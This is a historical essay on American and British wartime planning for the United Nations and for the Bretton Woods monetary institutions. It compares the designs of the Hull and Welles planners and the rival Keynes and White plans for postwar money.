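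The drafters also reused the Atlantic Charter's language. A State Department draft protocol that Welles sent to Roosevelt provides for a provisional council "pending the establishment of a wider and permanent system of general security", which is the exact published wording of the Charter's point eight. The four powers used similar words in Moscow when they agreed to consult one another until "a system of general security" began. The drafters evidently had the Charter in mind, but this does not show that it made them want an organization. The change in Roosevelt's view between 1942 and 1943 probably mattered more.

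### What the vague wording bought and cost

The Allies could agree early because their promises were vague. In 1941 Roosevelt could join Churchill in publishing war aims, the Atlantic Charter, while the United States was still neutral and without seeking Senate approval. The Soviet Union and nine governments and authorities based in London, most of them in exile, endorsed the Charter that September. A definite plan would have been hard to agree on in 1942, when Roosevelt opposed a world body and neither Churchill nor Stalin favored one. It might also have committed the planners to a design before they had worked out how to combine control by the great powers with membership for all countries.

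The promises mainly hurt people who took them literally. O'Sullivan argues that the Atlantic Charter, and Welles's speeches about it, raised expectations that the United States could not meet in Eastern Europe or the colonies. American officials later said that the Charter was a statement of aims and did not guarantee any specific action. By the late 1940s the United States was supporting colonial powers in some of the places Welles had hoped to see free.

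## How did the US State Department plan the United Nations?

Roosevelt opposed a world organization until early 1943, but his State Department had assumed since March 1942 that there would be one. A series of committees, most of them small and secret, worked out what it should look like. Harley Notter, who took part in this work, produced its official history, *Postwar foreign policy preparation, 1939-1945* (1949), which O'Sullivan still considers the most exhaustive account.

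### Planning before Pearl Harbor

Hull created the first committee, chaired by Welles, in the last days of 1939, after a memorandum from Leo Pasvolsky, the economist who advised him. According to Wertheim, its 15 members agreed that the United States would not join anything like the League. They wanted an economic organization for the whole world and separate political bodies for its regions. The European states would disarm and submit to a body with its own air force and no unanimity rule, while the United States kept to the Americas. One member admitted that he had drafted plans for a world order several times and destroyed them because they became too specific. The committee had built its plans around a conference of neutral countries, and it disbanded after the German conquests of May 1940 ended that idea.

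The Council on Foreign Relations continued the work. By the Council's own account, its editor, Hamilton Fish Armstrong, and its executive director had offered the Department their help on 12 September 1939, less than two weeks after Germany invaded Poland.

The Council's study groups, which worked for the Department until Pearl Harbor, began by asking how much of the world the United States needed to defend. In the summer of 1940 they expected it to hold a "quarter-sphere" from North America to the middle of Brazil, and their economists calculated that the American economy could manage fairly well by trading inside that area. After Britain survived the autumn, they extended the area to almost everything outside a German-dominated Europe and called it the Grand Area. In 1941 they proposed some kind of permanent political union with the British Commonwealth. They returned to the idea of a general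 organization only after the Atlantic Charter disappointed them. Arthur Sweetser, an American who had worked in the League's Secretariat, added a diplomatic reason to the domestic one. He argued that "alliance begets alliance", so an Anglo-American bloc might push the Soviet Union and others into forming their own.

The Department began to rebuild its staff early in 1941, when it set up a Division of Special Research under Pasvolsky. The Division gave the later committees people who could draft, though it had no mandate to negotiate.

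### The Advisory Committee and the quarrel between Hull and Welles

In October 1941 Welles drafted a letter asking Roosevelt to authorize full-scale planning. Hull signed a new version, which reached Roosevelt on 22 December, two weeks after the United States entered the war. Roosevelt approved it within a week.

By then Hull and Welles could barely work together. Roosevelt had known Welles since childhood and often dealt with him directly, and in August 1941 he had taken Welles instead of Hull to meet Churchill. In January 1942 Welles led the American delegation to a conference in Rio de Janeiro, where he accepted a resolution that only recommended breaking off relations with the Axis. Hull had wanted a stronger resolution. He shouted at Welles over the telephone and appealed to Roosevelt, who sided with Welles. Hull then drafted a cable replacing Welles, but gave up and took to his bed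 for a week. Berle wrote in his diary that he felt "several careers were ending that night".

Hull then left Washington on a long annual leave without having appointed the members of the new committee, so Welles sent out the invitations himself. The Advisory Committee first met in his office on 12 February 1942. O'Sullivan lists the members:

- From the government: Pasvolsky and Notter, two of Roosevelt's aides, and officials from the economic warfare and agriculture agencies. Berle, Dean Acheson and Herbert Feis of the State Department joined soon afterwards.
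- From outside: Armstrong; Norman Davis, a friend of Welles; the New York Times columnist Anne O'Hare McCormick; Myron Taylor, formerly of U.S. Steel; and Isaiah Bowman, whom Welles wanted for his experience of Wilson's Inquiry.
- From Congress: the Democratic senator Tom Connally and the Republican senator Warren Austin, who joined in the early summer of 1942. Two more senators and a representative from each party followed.

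The full committee met only four times, and its subcommittees did the work. Welles made himself chair of the subcommittee on political problems, which met weekly, first on 7 March and for the ninth time on 2 May. The Council on Foreign Relations supplied research secretaries, and its planners now sat with officials as members. In mid-July Welles set up another subcommittee, on international organization, and chaired that too. Its members included Bowman, Pasvolsky, Notter, the presidential aide Benjamin Cohen, the Department's legal adviser Green Hackworth and the historian James Shotwell, according to doc.surf's *Advisory Committee on Postwar Foreign Policy*.

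Roosevelt, who disliked committing himself early, told Welles to prepare alternatives for each problem so that he could "reach into a basket and fish out a number of solutions" when he needed them. Welles was the planners' main link to the White House, and he reported to Roosevelt over the head of Secretary of State Hull, who wanted to be rid of him.

### Why the planners wanted an organization before the armistice

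At the first meeting of the political subcommittee, on 7 March 1942, Welles told the members that they should "definitely assume" an international political organization. They hardly discussed what it would look like and talked mostly about when to hold a peace conference. They concluded that the conference should take place during the war, because the American will to deal with the peace might not last afterwards.

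Two weeks later they extended this reasoning to the organization. Cohen warned that the public might stop supporting the program if they delayed, and said that intensive work now would let ideas settle before the armistice. Welles agreed that postponement would give opinion "time to veer away". He considered it decided that the United States should set up the organization before the war was over.

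Welles observed that every opinion poll showed a public willing to join an organization "with teeth", but the planners did not expect this support to last. They thought isolationism had declined only because of the war, and that by the time a settlement reached the Senate, people would be tired and eager to return to ordinary life. This fear was reasonable, because they had seen opinion change this way after 1918.

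By August 1943 Pasvolsky had a second set of reasons, concerning the Allies, which he gave to Hull in papers the Department later printed as *The Secretary of State's Special Assistant (Pasvolsky) to the Secretary of State*. He expected the alliance to loosen as the war drew to a close, and he thought that inviting Moscow to take part at every stage would test Soviet intentions while there was still time to plan around a refusal. Other governments were uneasy that the United States had called the talks on food, relief and money more or less on its own, and Pasvolsky thought Britain might start competing initiatives. He proposed a provisional organization of the wartime allies that would begin with definite tasks, such as drawing up surrender terms, and grow into the permanent one as it proved itself. The Allies instead went straight to the permanent organization, which therefore began work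 with no track record.

### Who would sit on the council

The planners settled the basic structure at their fourth meeting, on 28 March 1942. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps China or France would make the decisions. Four or five small countries, each representing a region in rotation, could sit with them if they gave up the veto that every member of the League's Council had held. Berle objected that this repeated the League's design. Bowman answered that the great powers would keep control behind the scenes, and Welles said more bluntly that they needed "a sop for the smaller states".

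In the summer his new subcommittee decided, after some hesitation, to keep an assembly of all members so that small and defeated countries could air their grievances. It dropped the Covenant's advance promises to act against aggressors, which were in Article 10 and Article 16 (on sanctions). The council would decide case by case what counted as a threat and whether to act. Shotwell had spent much of the 1920s and 1930s looking for a legal definition of aggression so that states could bind themselves to punish it. He now argued that identifying aggression was a political matter for a political body.

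Welles wanted to build the organization on regional leagues, with armed forces at its disposal and a trusteeship system for colonies. A draft constitution of March 1943 required all members to make their forces and facilities available to the great powers. A later version is dated 14 July 1943, according to a note in the State Department's published records. Welles's design, usually called regional, and Hull's, usually called universal, both included an assembly of all members. They differed on whether regional bodies would stand between the member states and the council.

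Welles left the State Department before he could defend his design. In September 1940 a railway porter complained that Welles, who was drunk, had propositioned porters on a train. Sex between men was then a crime, and many people assumed that it exposed an official to blackmail. Roosevelt helped keep the matter quiet for three years, while Hull and William Bullitt, a former ambassador and old rival of Welles, urged Congress and the newspapers to take it up. It reached the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in the summer of 1943, and Welles resigned that August.

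His departure ended the personal quarrel and put Hull's adviser Pasvolsky in charge of the drafting, but it did not immediately settle the question of regions. Pasvolsky's papers from that month still included a council on which regional groups would choose the smaller members. Europe and the American republics would choose two each, and the Far East, the British Dominions, and the Near and Middle East together with Africa would choose one each. He also listed the League's mixture of permanent, semi-permanent and elected seats, and a simplified version of it, but called all three solutions "intrinsically unsatisfactory". The objection to regional seats was that a small country would lose its separate identity if another government spoke for its whole region, which would widen the gap between it and the great powers.

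### The plan of 29 December 1943

After the Moscow Declaration, Hull's advisers formed the Informal Political Agenda Group, which met ten times between 9 and 23 December. On 21 December Roosevelt asked for the Department's latest ideas, and Hull sent him the result on 29 December. The text appears in the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt*.

Roosevelt had just described a different plan to Stalin at Tehran. According to the State Department's record, an executive committee would deal with food, health and economic questions, and a separate body, the "Four Policemen", would deal with the peace. Asked whether the committee could bind other countries, Roosevelt replied that Congress would not accept binding decisions from it. Hull's plan gave one council, with elected members, the power both to settle disputes and to enforce the peace, and required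 every member of the organization to accept the council's decisions in disputes as binding.

| Question | Subcommittees, 1942 | Pasvolsky, August 1943 | Plan of 29 December 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent members | Three great powers, perhaps with France or China | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China | The same four |
| Smaller members | Four or five | Three to seven | Three at first, or three to eleven, or none |
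| How they are chosen | One for each region, in rotation | By regional groups, or by negotiation | The Assembly elects them each year |
| Veto | Great powers only | Any of the four | Any of the four, or none if three agree |
| Assembly | A place to air grievances | General conferences when needed | Meets every year; elects and recommends |

Every draft gave the four great powers permanent seats and removed the small countries' individual vetoes. The drafters dropped the regional seats. They could not agree on the veto for enforcement and dispute settlement, so they gave the President two alternatives. The first required all four permanent members to agree. The second required only three of the four, with three further options for the member that stayed out.

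If the United States, Britain and China wanted to use force against an aggressor and the Soviet Union did not, the unanimity rule would prevent the council from acting. The first of the three options would require the Soviet Union to take part anyway. The second would let it stay out if it had voted against the action, but not if it had abstained. The third would let it stay out in either case. Under the second and third options, the Soviet Union could stay out only if it did not obstruct the others.

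Under the first option, Britain, the Soviet Union and China could also have committed American forces against an American vote, which would have alarmed senators more than Article 10 had. Under the unanimity rule, no obligation to act would arise without a decision that the United States could block. This answered the Reservationists' main objection to the Covenant.

The drafters also barred any party to a dispute, even a great power, from voting on it. They required members to submit all disputes suitable for legal judgment to an international court and obey its rulings, whereas the Charter later let states choose whether to accept the court's jurisdiction.

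Hull told the President that the entire plan rested on two assumptions: that the four powers would consider themselves morally bound not to go to war against each other or anyone else, and that each would keep adequate forces and be willing to use them. The plan itself could not ensure either. Roosevelt gave his general approval on 3 February 1944 and initialled the memorandum "OK FDR".

Over the next five months Pasvolsky's staff narrowed the alternatives. The text of 18 July 1944 set the council at eleven seats and still required all the permanent members to agree on important decisions, but it left open how a great power would vote in a dispute involving itself. The State Department told Moscow that it was ready to discuss any or all of the text, which became the Americans' starting point at Dumbarton Oaks.

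### The British planners

Britain assigned far fewer people to the subject. Jebb ran a small Foreign Office department that handled postwar questions, and Charles Webster, a historian of nineteenth-century diplomacy, did much of the drafting with him. Prime Minister Churchill was an obstacle because in 1942 and 1943 he favored a Council of Europe with an international police force.

The American papers show that in the summer of 1943 the British government proposed machinery to supervise the surrender and occupation of enemy countries. It would have operated only in Europe, where it would also have handled refugees, transport and power. Pasvolsky wanted one arrangement for the whole world. Early in 1944 a British diplomat, Michael Wright, brought him a list of topics on which the Foreign Office was writing papers. According to Pasvolsky's note of the meeting, the list was also meant as an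 agenda for the coming talks. It covered the assembly, the council and its "question of unanimity", regional defense arrangements, shared bases, and whether a world economic body should have its own general staff. Wright asked when the American list would be ready, and Pasvolsky hoped to have it within days.

The historian Andrew Ehrhardt argues that London let Washington take the credit for the organization. British officials would have had good reason to, since the Senate had rejected the League and an American plan stood a better chance there than a British one. The list of topics contains questions but no answers, which fits his argument but would fit equally well if a smaller staff had not finished its papers. By early 1944 the two governments were thinking about much the same problems, and Washington already had a complete draft that the president had approved.

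### Did the planners want a world organization or American leadership?

Wertheim argues that American officials and their advisers decided in 1940 and 1941 that the United States should be the dominant military power after the war, and that for a time they saw no need for a world body. They took up the idea because they feared that voters would refuse to support open domination, alone or with Britain. An organization of all countries would make American power look like the fulfillment of Wilson's ideals. He concludes that they valued it as a tool for "projecting and in no way constraining American power".

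Wertheim's best evidence is the planners' private language, especially their talk of a "sop" for small states. Roosevelt spoke similarly to Anthony Eden in March 1943, when he said that the small countries would meet once a year or so to "blow off steam". The timing also supports Wertheim's argument, since the same people had planned for an Anglo-American police force only months earlier.

Other scholars judge the Americans more favorably. The political scientist John Ikenberry argues that the United States was a reluctant superpower that accepted institutional limits on its power so that others would accept its leadership. Robert Hilderbrand, in his history of Dumbarton Oaks, writes that the State Department's planners had larger hopes for international organization, but that the great powers' national ambitions defeated those hopes in 1944. Wertheim replies that the planners themselves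 had national ambitions from the autumn of 1940.

The plan of December 1943 fits Wertheim's account less well than the minutes of 1942, on which he mostly relies. A group that wanted no constraint on American power would hardly have offered the President a rule under which three other governments could commit American troops, a court whose judgments the United States had to obey, or a council on which it could not vote in its own disputes. The unanimity rule came first in the text and was adopted, so he is closer to being right about the outcome than about what the drafters were willing to consider.

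The planners may have found the two motives harder to separate than their historians have. O'Sullivan describes Welles as a man who thought that free trade, self-government and American prosperity went together, and who believed that Americans would sacrifice more readily for ideals than for interests. He could therefore call the assembly a sop in committee and praise Wilson in a cathedral without feeling that he had contradicted himself. If the polls that Welles cited were right, most Americans already wanted to join a strong international organization, so officials who built one were giving voters what they had asked for while also serving their own purposes.

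## What did Keynes and White each propose for postwar money?

While the State Department's committees were designing a council and an assembly, finance officials in London and Washington were planning the postwar monetary system. Keynes proposed an international bank, and White proposed a pool of gold and currencies. Both governments published their plans in April 1943.

### Article VII and the first drafts

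In Article VII of the Lend-Lease agreement, signed on 23 February 1942, Britain and the United States agreed not to discriminate against each other's trade. Washington considered this promise a fair return for war supplies, according to *The Bretton Woods Debates* (1994), a memoir by Mikesell, an economist who joined White's staff in September 1942. The promise was awkward for Britain because a country short of dollars could use discriminatory tariffs and import permits to buy less from America while still trading freely with others. If Britain gave up these measures, it would need another way to get through a deficit.

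Keynes had encountered the American demand in Washington in the summer of 1941, months before the agreement was final. On 8 September he circulated the first draft of his Clearing Union inside the British Treasury, according to a volume of documents from the IMF (1996). Besides Article VII, he had an earlier prompt. Mikesell notes that in November 1940 the Ministry of Information had asked Keynes to answer German propaganda for a "New Order" that included a payments system run from Berlin. In March 1942 the Treasury printed his plan in a memorandum on the coming Article VII talks. The University of Tokyo's catalogue entry *The Clearing Union* quotes Keynes's biographer Roy Harrod recalling that people at first thought the paper impractical.

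According to Treasury legend, Morgenthau dreamed of an international currency on the night of 13 December 1941 and telephoned White about it the next morning. White answered on 30 December with an outline of a fund and a bank. He had material to draw on, since he and his staff had helped prepare a proposal for an Inter-American Bank in 1940 and the Treasury already ran a fund for stabilizing the dollar. White's colleague Frank Coe later said that White wrote his first outline in the summer or early autumn of 1941. If so, Keynes and White started at about the same time, probably without knowing of each other's work.

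Keynes and White agreed on what had gone wrong. According to an IMF history, White argued in his first plan that countries had put up trade barriers between the wars because they lacked gold, and that a common fund would let them manage with less of it. Keynes wanted to protect countries from the same pressure. Both plans aimed to stop chance events, such as advances in gold mining, from determining the amount of international money, according to the Bank of England's wartime history. The Australian official Coombs, who discussed the plans with both Treasuries, concluded in *Memorandum by Coombs* (1943) that the two plans had basically the same objectives.

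### The Clearing Union

When one customer of a bank writes a check to another, the bank lowers one balance and raises the other, and no money leaves the bank. In *Proposals for an International Clearing Union*, Keynes (1942) suggested that central banks settle payments in the same way. Each would hold an account with the Union in a new unit, the bancor, which would have a fixed but adjustable value in gold. Because credits could only move from one account to another, the Union could never run out of money to honor a payment.

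Suppose a British miller buys American wheat. He pays pounds to his bank, which passes them to the Bank of England. The Clearing Union then lowers Britain's balance and raises America's, and the Federal Reserve pays dollars to the exporter's bank. Britain now owes the Union rather than the United States. If Britain also sells machinery to France, the credit from that sale cancels part of the debit from the wheat. Such offsetting had become difficult before the war because many governments allowed foreigners to spend their earnings only in the country where they had earned them.

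Under Keynes's plan, members would pay nothing in. Each could overdraw its account up to a quota, which Keynes suggested setting at 75 percent of its average yearly exports and imports before the war. In *British and American Plans for International Currency Stabilization*, a comparison for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Riddle (1943) calculated that quotas would total about $30 billion if every country except the wartime enemies joined. Members could buy bancor, the plan's currency, with gold, but nobody could demand gold for bancor. Riddle thought "clearing" was the wrong word for this arrangement because it was a way of giving credit.

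Keynes wanted to put pressure on surplus countries as well as those in deficit. Under the version of April 1943, a member would pay 1 percent a year on the part of its average balance above a quarter of its quota, and a further 1 percent on the part above half, whether the balance was a credit or a debit. Take a country with a quota of 100 and a balance of 60:

- It pays 1 percent on the 35 above a quarter of its quota, which is 0.35.
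- It pays another 1 percent on the 10 above half its quota, which is 0.10.
- The total is 0.45 a year, for a surplus of 60 as for a deficit of 60.

The deficit country could add only 25 a year to its debt without permission, so it would normally reach 60 in the third year. After its debt had averaged more than 25 for two years, it could devalue once, by up to 5 percent. When it asked to go above 50, the Governing Board could require it to devalue further, stop capital from leaving the country, or hand over some of its gold. If its debt had averaged more than 75 for a year, the Board could have asked it to take corrective measures and, after two more years without improvement, declared it in default.

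The surplus country with a credit of 60 would have to discuss remedies with the Board after a year. It might expand demand at home, raise the value of its currency, cut its tariffs or lend more abroad, but it would make the final decision itself. Both countries would pay the same charge, but only the debtor would have to follow the Board's orders.

Even the charge was mild, at 0.45 on a balance of 60, or 0.75 percent. A surplus country could avoid it by lending its credit to a country in deficit, and Keynes wrote that the charges were "not absolutely essential". Kregel describes a harsher scheme, in which unused credits would eventually have lapsed. Riddle lists no such rule among the published provisions, so Kregel may have been describing another version.

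### What the Clearing Union might have cost the United States

Members would have to accept bancor as payment for whatever other members owed them, according to *Monetary Plan*, a newspaper summary of the British White Paper. If every other country overdrew its full quota to buy American goods, the United States would hold all the resulting credits. Its own quota was about 14 percent of the $30 billion total, so it could in theory hold nearly $26 billion in credits. Riddle thought its holdings could reach half that figure or more after some years if creditor countries never spent their balances.

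The Federal Reserve had its own worry about Keynes's plan, which Gardner explained in *The British Proposal for an "International Clearing Union"*, a confidential memorandum to its chairman. To buy bancor, the Federal Reserve would create dollars, which American exporters would deposit in their banks. The banks' reserves would grow, allowing them to lend more. The Federal Reserve could normally drain reserves by selling government bonds to the public, but here it would have gained only bancor, which the public could not buy. Gardner counted about $10 billion of gold in foreign hands and as much as $25 billion of new bancor, any of which might flow to the United States as gold had in the 1930s.

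Keynes saw a great advantage in the fact that no parliament would have to vote money for the scheme. Gardner considered this part of the danger and asked whether the Board should insist on financing the scheme through ordinary appropriations. He also pointed out that votes would be allocated according to prewar trade. The United States would have fewer votes than Britain alone and less than half as many as the British Empire, and most of the countries whose support it needed would be prospective debtors. It could leave only on a year's notice, during which its credits would continue to grow.

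The charge on creditors attracted more notice than it deserved. Riddle found it hard to imagine the United States agreeing to it. With a quota of about $4.2 billion, the United States would have paid roughly $170 million a year on a credit of $10 billion. Holding the credit would have been a larger sacrifice, because it earned no interest and the United States could use it only by buying, lending or investing abroad.

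### The Stabilization Fund

White wanted members to put up the money in advance. The revised draft that the Treasury released on 20 August 1943 provided for a fund of at least $5 billion. Each country's quota would depend on its gold and foreign exchange, international payments and national income, and the country would pay it partly in gold and partly in its own currency and securities. A country in deficit would then buy foreign currency from the Fund with its own. The Fund would use its own unit, the unitas, only for accounts. Keynes told the House of Lords in May 1943 that both "bancor" and "unitas" were bad names.

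The Fund would have handled the same deficit of 60 differently. Suppose a country with a quota of 100 has paid the Fund 30 in gold and 70 in its own currency, and its whole deficit is with one surplus country that has the same quota and has paid in the same amounts.

The deficit country uses its own currency to buy 60 of the other country's from the Fund. The Fund then holds 130 of the deficit country's currency, 30 more than the quota, and may charge at least 1 percent a year on the excess, or 0.30, payable in gold. If the country is using up its credit too fast, the Fund may also attach conditions to further sales of currency to it. The country must offer the Fund half of any gold and foreign money it gains above what it held on joining.

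The surplus country would pay no charge, and the Fund's stock of its currency would fall from 70 to 10. The Fund could sell the first 50 on its own authority, but selling the last 10 would take the stock below 20 percent of the quota and so require the consent of that country's representative. The country had already paid in its 100 and would owe nothing more. Likewise, an American quota of $2 billion would have fixed the American obligation at $2 billion, although Washington could choose to lend more.

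The Fund could run out of dollars if most members were in deficit with the United States. White's answer is usually called the scarce-currency clause. The Fund would send the surplus country a report on the shortage with recommendations, which it could make public, and would try to borrow more of the currency. Meanwhile it would ration what it had left. Importers could not then buy all the American goods they wanted, but they could still buy from other countries. White had therefore allowed, in an emergency, the kind of discrimination that Article VII was meant to end, and most of it would have fallen on American exports.

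White's plan set initial exchange rates at the dollar values of 1 July 1943. Later changes required three-quarters of the votes, including that of the country concerned. In the first three years, however, a simple majority was enough, and a country needed only to notify and consult the Fund to change its rate by up to 10 percent.

The first full draft, of April 1942, went much further. It would have required members to begin lowering tariffs within a year of joining and to ask the Fund's consent before subsidizing exports. The Fund could also have objected to banking or price policies that threatened a serious imbalance in a country's payments. Mikesell was astounded by the number of powers and thought some clearly unsuitable for a financial institution. Riddle's summary of the 1943 draft does not mention these powers.

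### The separate bank

White's draft of April 1942 describes both the Fund and a bank for reconstruction. He wanted both running by the end of the war and wrote that being unprepared would be "ill-advised, if not positively dangerous".

Keynes proposed no second institution, but he suggested that agencies for relief, investment and surplus commodities might overdraw accounts at the Clearing Union. Gardner thought the United States could have to provide tens of billions of dollars in total for the basic stabilization scheme, these extra uses and the wartime debts that Britain might pay off through the Union.

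The Bank attracted much less discussion than the Fund. In October 1943 the British Chancellor, Sir John Anderson, told the House of Commons that he had only just received the American text, although Hansard's *United Nations Bank* records a member asking whether the Treasury had already had a draft since April. The delay mattered because it was hard to separate the Fund's temporary credits from the Bank's long-term loans. Riddle pointed out that a country importing more than it could pay for would show a deficit whatever it was importing, so the stabilization agency would end up financing reconstruction too. The dollar shortage after the war justified this concern.

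### The two plans compared

The figures below come mostly from Riddle and assume that all countries except the wartime enemies join.

| | Clearing Union, April 1943 | Stabilization Fund, August 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Overdrafts of about $30 billion; members pay nothing in | At least $5 billion in gold, currencies and securities |
| Who bears adjustment | Debtors must follow orders; creditors pay the same charge and must discuss remedies | Mostly debtors; creditors receive reports and recommendations |
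| American exposure | Nearly $26 billion in theory | The American quota, perhaps $2 billion, unless Washington lends more |
| Voting | In proportion to quota: Britain 16 percent, the whole Empire 35, the United States 14 | 100 votes each, plus one for every $1 million of quota; no country above 20 percent |
| Changes in exchange rates | Need the Board's permission, except one devaluation of up to 5 percent | Need three-quarters of the votes; easier in the first three years |
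| Powers over members | May require devaluation, capital controls or surrender of gold; may declare default | May set conditions, require collateral and ration scarce currencies |

White's voting rule would have given the United States 2,100 votes on a quota of $2 billion. If about forty countries had joined with quotas totaling $5 billion, this would have been slightly more than a fifth of all votes, so the 20 percent limit would have applied. With that share, the United States could have blocked any decision that needed 85 percent, such as a change in the gold value of the unitas, but it would have needed allies to block a change in another country's exchange rate.

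### Did each country simply write its own interest?

Britain expected to end the war as a debtor. Gardner estimated that it might hold $5 billion of blocked balances, money that other countries owned but could not freely spend. The United States held most of the world's gold, and Riddle expected it to have a large trade surplus for several years. Britain therefore had reason to want large credits, lenient conditions and pressure on surplus countries, while the United States had reason to want a limit on its lending and strong influence over borrowers.

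Keynes's plan offered six times as much credit as the minimum in White's plan and put a charge on creditor countries. White's plan limited the American contribution and tied votes to subscriptions. Keynes's formula, which based quotas on trade, also suited Britain, which had traded more than the United States before the war, whereas White's formula favored the Americans by counting gold and national income.

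Other provisions went against the interests of the country proposing them. A debtor should value the freedom to devalue, yet White's draft allowed a change of 10 percent without approval in the first three years, while Keynes's allowed a single change of 5 percent. Keynes's 1942 text had been looser, with a waiting period of one year instead of two. He also gave the Board sweeping powers over countries in Britain's expected position. By Gardner's reading, the Board could have ordered a country to reduce even a small overdraft if it considered the amount excessive. White included a clause for rationing dollars, and his first draft would have required the United States to lower its tariffs.

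National interest is a better predictor of who would pay for and control the institution than of its detailed rules. Even the voting rule was negotiable. In May 1943 the Chancellor, Sir Kingsley Wood, told the Commons that something like the American formula might suit the Clearing Union equally well, according to Hansard's *Post War International Currency*.

### Why did White's plan win?

Most of the Fund's design came from White. American power is the obvious explanation, since every other country expected to need dollars and only the United States could supply them. Boughton (2002), in *Why White, Not Keynes*, accepts this explanation but considers it incomplete. He draws on White's economic papers to argue that the two men also held different views, with White more multilateral than Keynes and more concerned with monetary discipline.

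The early drafts support the point about multilateralism, at least on who should design the new system. In January 1942 White suggested sending his proposal to all the United Nations at the same time, and he later pressed for a conference. Keynes wanted Britain and the United States to write the charter, bring in Russia and perhaps a few others as founders, and then admit the rest. He wrote that this would avoid the "delays and confused counsels" of an international conference, and that for at least five years the founders might outvote everybody else. White did not treat countries equally either. He gave the four great powers the most votes and permanent seats on the board, much as the State Department's planners did with their council.

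Keynes's plan was the more international of the two in its handling of payments. Each country in the Clearing Union would have had a single balance with all the others combined, so a surplus with one could cover a deficit with another. White's Fund would have sold a currency mainly to meet a deficit with the country that issued it. In his first speech in the House of Lords, quoted in Exante Data's *The International Clearing Union* (2023), Keynes described his bancor as "a universal money".

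Boughton's point about discipline also needs some qualification. White kept the pool of credit small and tied currencies closely to gold. But Riddle observed that neither plan tested whether a country deserved its first loans, and he expected the Fund to be too generous with new members. Keynes proposed a large pool with stricter supervision, and he specified more exactly what the authorities could do to a country that had borrowed too much.

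American opinion was also less uniform than an explanation based only on power would suggest. *International Adjustment of Exchange Rates*, a set of recommendations for United States policy, favored an international institution but left open whether it should be a fund or a clearing union. Americans could thus want stable currencies without wanting White's plan. Still, the Clearing Union would have required Washington to accept a liability many times larger than White's plan did, and London could not compel it to. White's ideas probably explain the form of the American plan, and American power probably explains why it prevailed over the British one. White's first draft also included powers over tariffs and prices, which served no obvious creditor interest and were later dropped.

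By early 1943 the argument already involved more than two governments. *Attlee to Commonwealth Government* (Attlee, 1943) told the Dominions that the British, who had discussed the plan with Dominion experts the previous autumn, were sending it to the Soviet and Chinese governments in February and preparing to show it to the European governments in London. In Washington, White chaired the technical committee that had studied the subject since May 1942. Acheson, Berle and Pasvolsky, who were also planning the security organization, often attended. In July 1943 Canada published a compromise with a capital of $8 billion, which would have required members to lend up to half their quotas in addition. Mikesell writes that there was no time to debate more than the two main plans.

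The British and American experts published a merged text in April 1944, which The Spectator (1944) called "White very much whittled down". The text kept White's method of selling one currency for another but dropped both the bancor and the unitas. It also gave countries more freedom to change their exchange rates than either Keynes or White had proposed.

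## How did 44 nations agree on the Fund and the Bank in three weeks?

They had agreed on most of it beforehand. When the conference opened at Bretton Woods on 1 July 1944, American and British officials had been negotiating over White's and Keynes's plans for more than a year, and they had published the principles of the Fund in April. The delegates spent three weeks turning the principles into legal text and arguing over how much each country would pay in, how much it could borrow and how many votes it would have.

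| Date and place | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 1943, Washington | Experts from 19 countries | Comments on the American, British and Canadian plans |
| 15 September – 9 October 1943, Washington | American and British officials, in nine meetings | Draft principles for the Fund, with several points in dispute |
| 21 April 1944 | The same two governments, with support from others | The Joint Statement by Experts |
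| 15–30 June 1944, Atlantic City | 17 countries | Working drafts for the Fund and the Bank |
| 1–22 July 1944, Bretton Woods | 44 countries | Articles of Agreement for both |

### The Joint Statement

By September 1943 the British had given up hope of the Clearing Union and, according to Mikesell, wanted changes to White's plan that Parliament could accept. Keynes made one more attempt at an international currency, proposing that members draw unitas from the Fund instead of dollars or pounds and that every member accept unitas in payment. White regarded this as the Clearing Union under another name, because the United States would have had to supply dollars for whatever the others drew. The two sides dropped the unitas altogether.

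The British and Americans argued longest about the conditions on borrowing. Keynes thought that governments would give up their trade and currency controls only if they could count on the credit. White wanted the Fund to be able to refuse a loan. On 8 October the Americans accepted Keynes's limits on the amount. A member could buy foreign currency worth 25 percent of its quota in any twelve months, until the Fund held twice the quota in that member's own currency. But after six to twelve months' notice, the Fund could cut off a member that was using the credit to put off correcting its deficit. Keynes asked that the Fund give no notice until its holdings of the member's currency passed 166 percent of the quota, but White refused.

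Suppose a country with a quota of 100 has paid 25 in gold and 75 in its own currency. It can buy 25 in foreign currency a year for five years, which raises the Fund's holdings of its currency from 75 to 200. The American draft allowed the Fund to give notice at any point, while Keynes's amendment would have made it wait until the country had bought 91, in the fourth year.

The British did better on exchange rates. As The Spectator explained, a member could change its rate by 10 percent on its own. The Fund had to permit a larger change if the country needed it to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term the negotiators left undefined. It could not object to the country's domestic policies, and a member could leave at any time without notice. The magazine thought it a little harsh that the Fund could not even tell a member it was importing too many luxuries.

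Federal Reserve chairman Marriner Eccles welcomed an agreement among experts from 34 nations (*Statement of Marriner S. Eccles*, 1944). Mikesell describes a narrower agreement among the Americans, British and Canadians, who then largely imposed it on everybody else. Most of the other industrial countries had only governments in exile, which carried little weight.

The Joint Statement was not formally binding, but *Outline of Principal Points To Be Covered in Discussion*, a paper of the time on both plans, notes that in practice the governments were committed, except that "Congress can refuse to ratify". Roosevelt told the American delegates to keep to the statement at Bretton Woods. Some understandings may have stayed private. Gardner (1944), a memorandum to Eccles in *Documents on the Monetary Fund and Investment Bank*, mentions points of Anglo-American agreement in the October minutes that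 the two sides had never intended to include, apparently meaning in the published text.

### Atlantic City

In June 1944 delegations from 17 countries met without the press for two weeks in Atlantic City, New Jersey. They proposed about seventy amendments, many of them to the Joint Statement. Mikesell recalls that American Treasury economists spent much of the meeting writing memoranda on why the United States should reject the amendments.

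The meeting achieved more on the Bank, which the Joint Statement did not cover. While crossing the Atlantic, the British and other delegations had written a text that became known as the Boat Draft. It emphasized guaranteeing loans over making them. The Bank could lend at most 20 percent of its subscribed capital and could call on the other 80 percent only to cover defaults. Of the $10 billion in capital that the Americans had suggested, $2 billion would have been available to lend and $8 billion would have backed the Bank's guarantees and its own borrowing. The Americans accepted this arrangement. It suited Britain, which did not expect to borrow from the Bank and wanted to pay in as little as possible.

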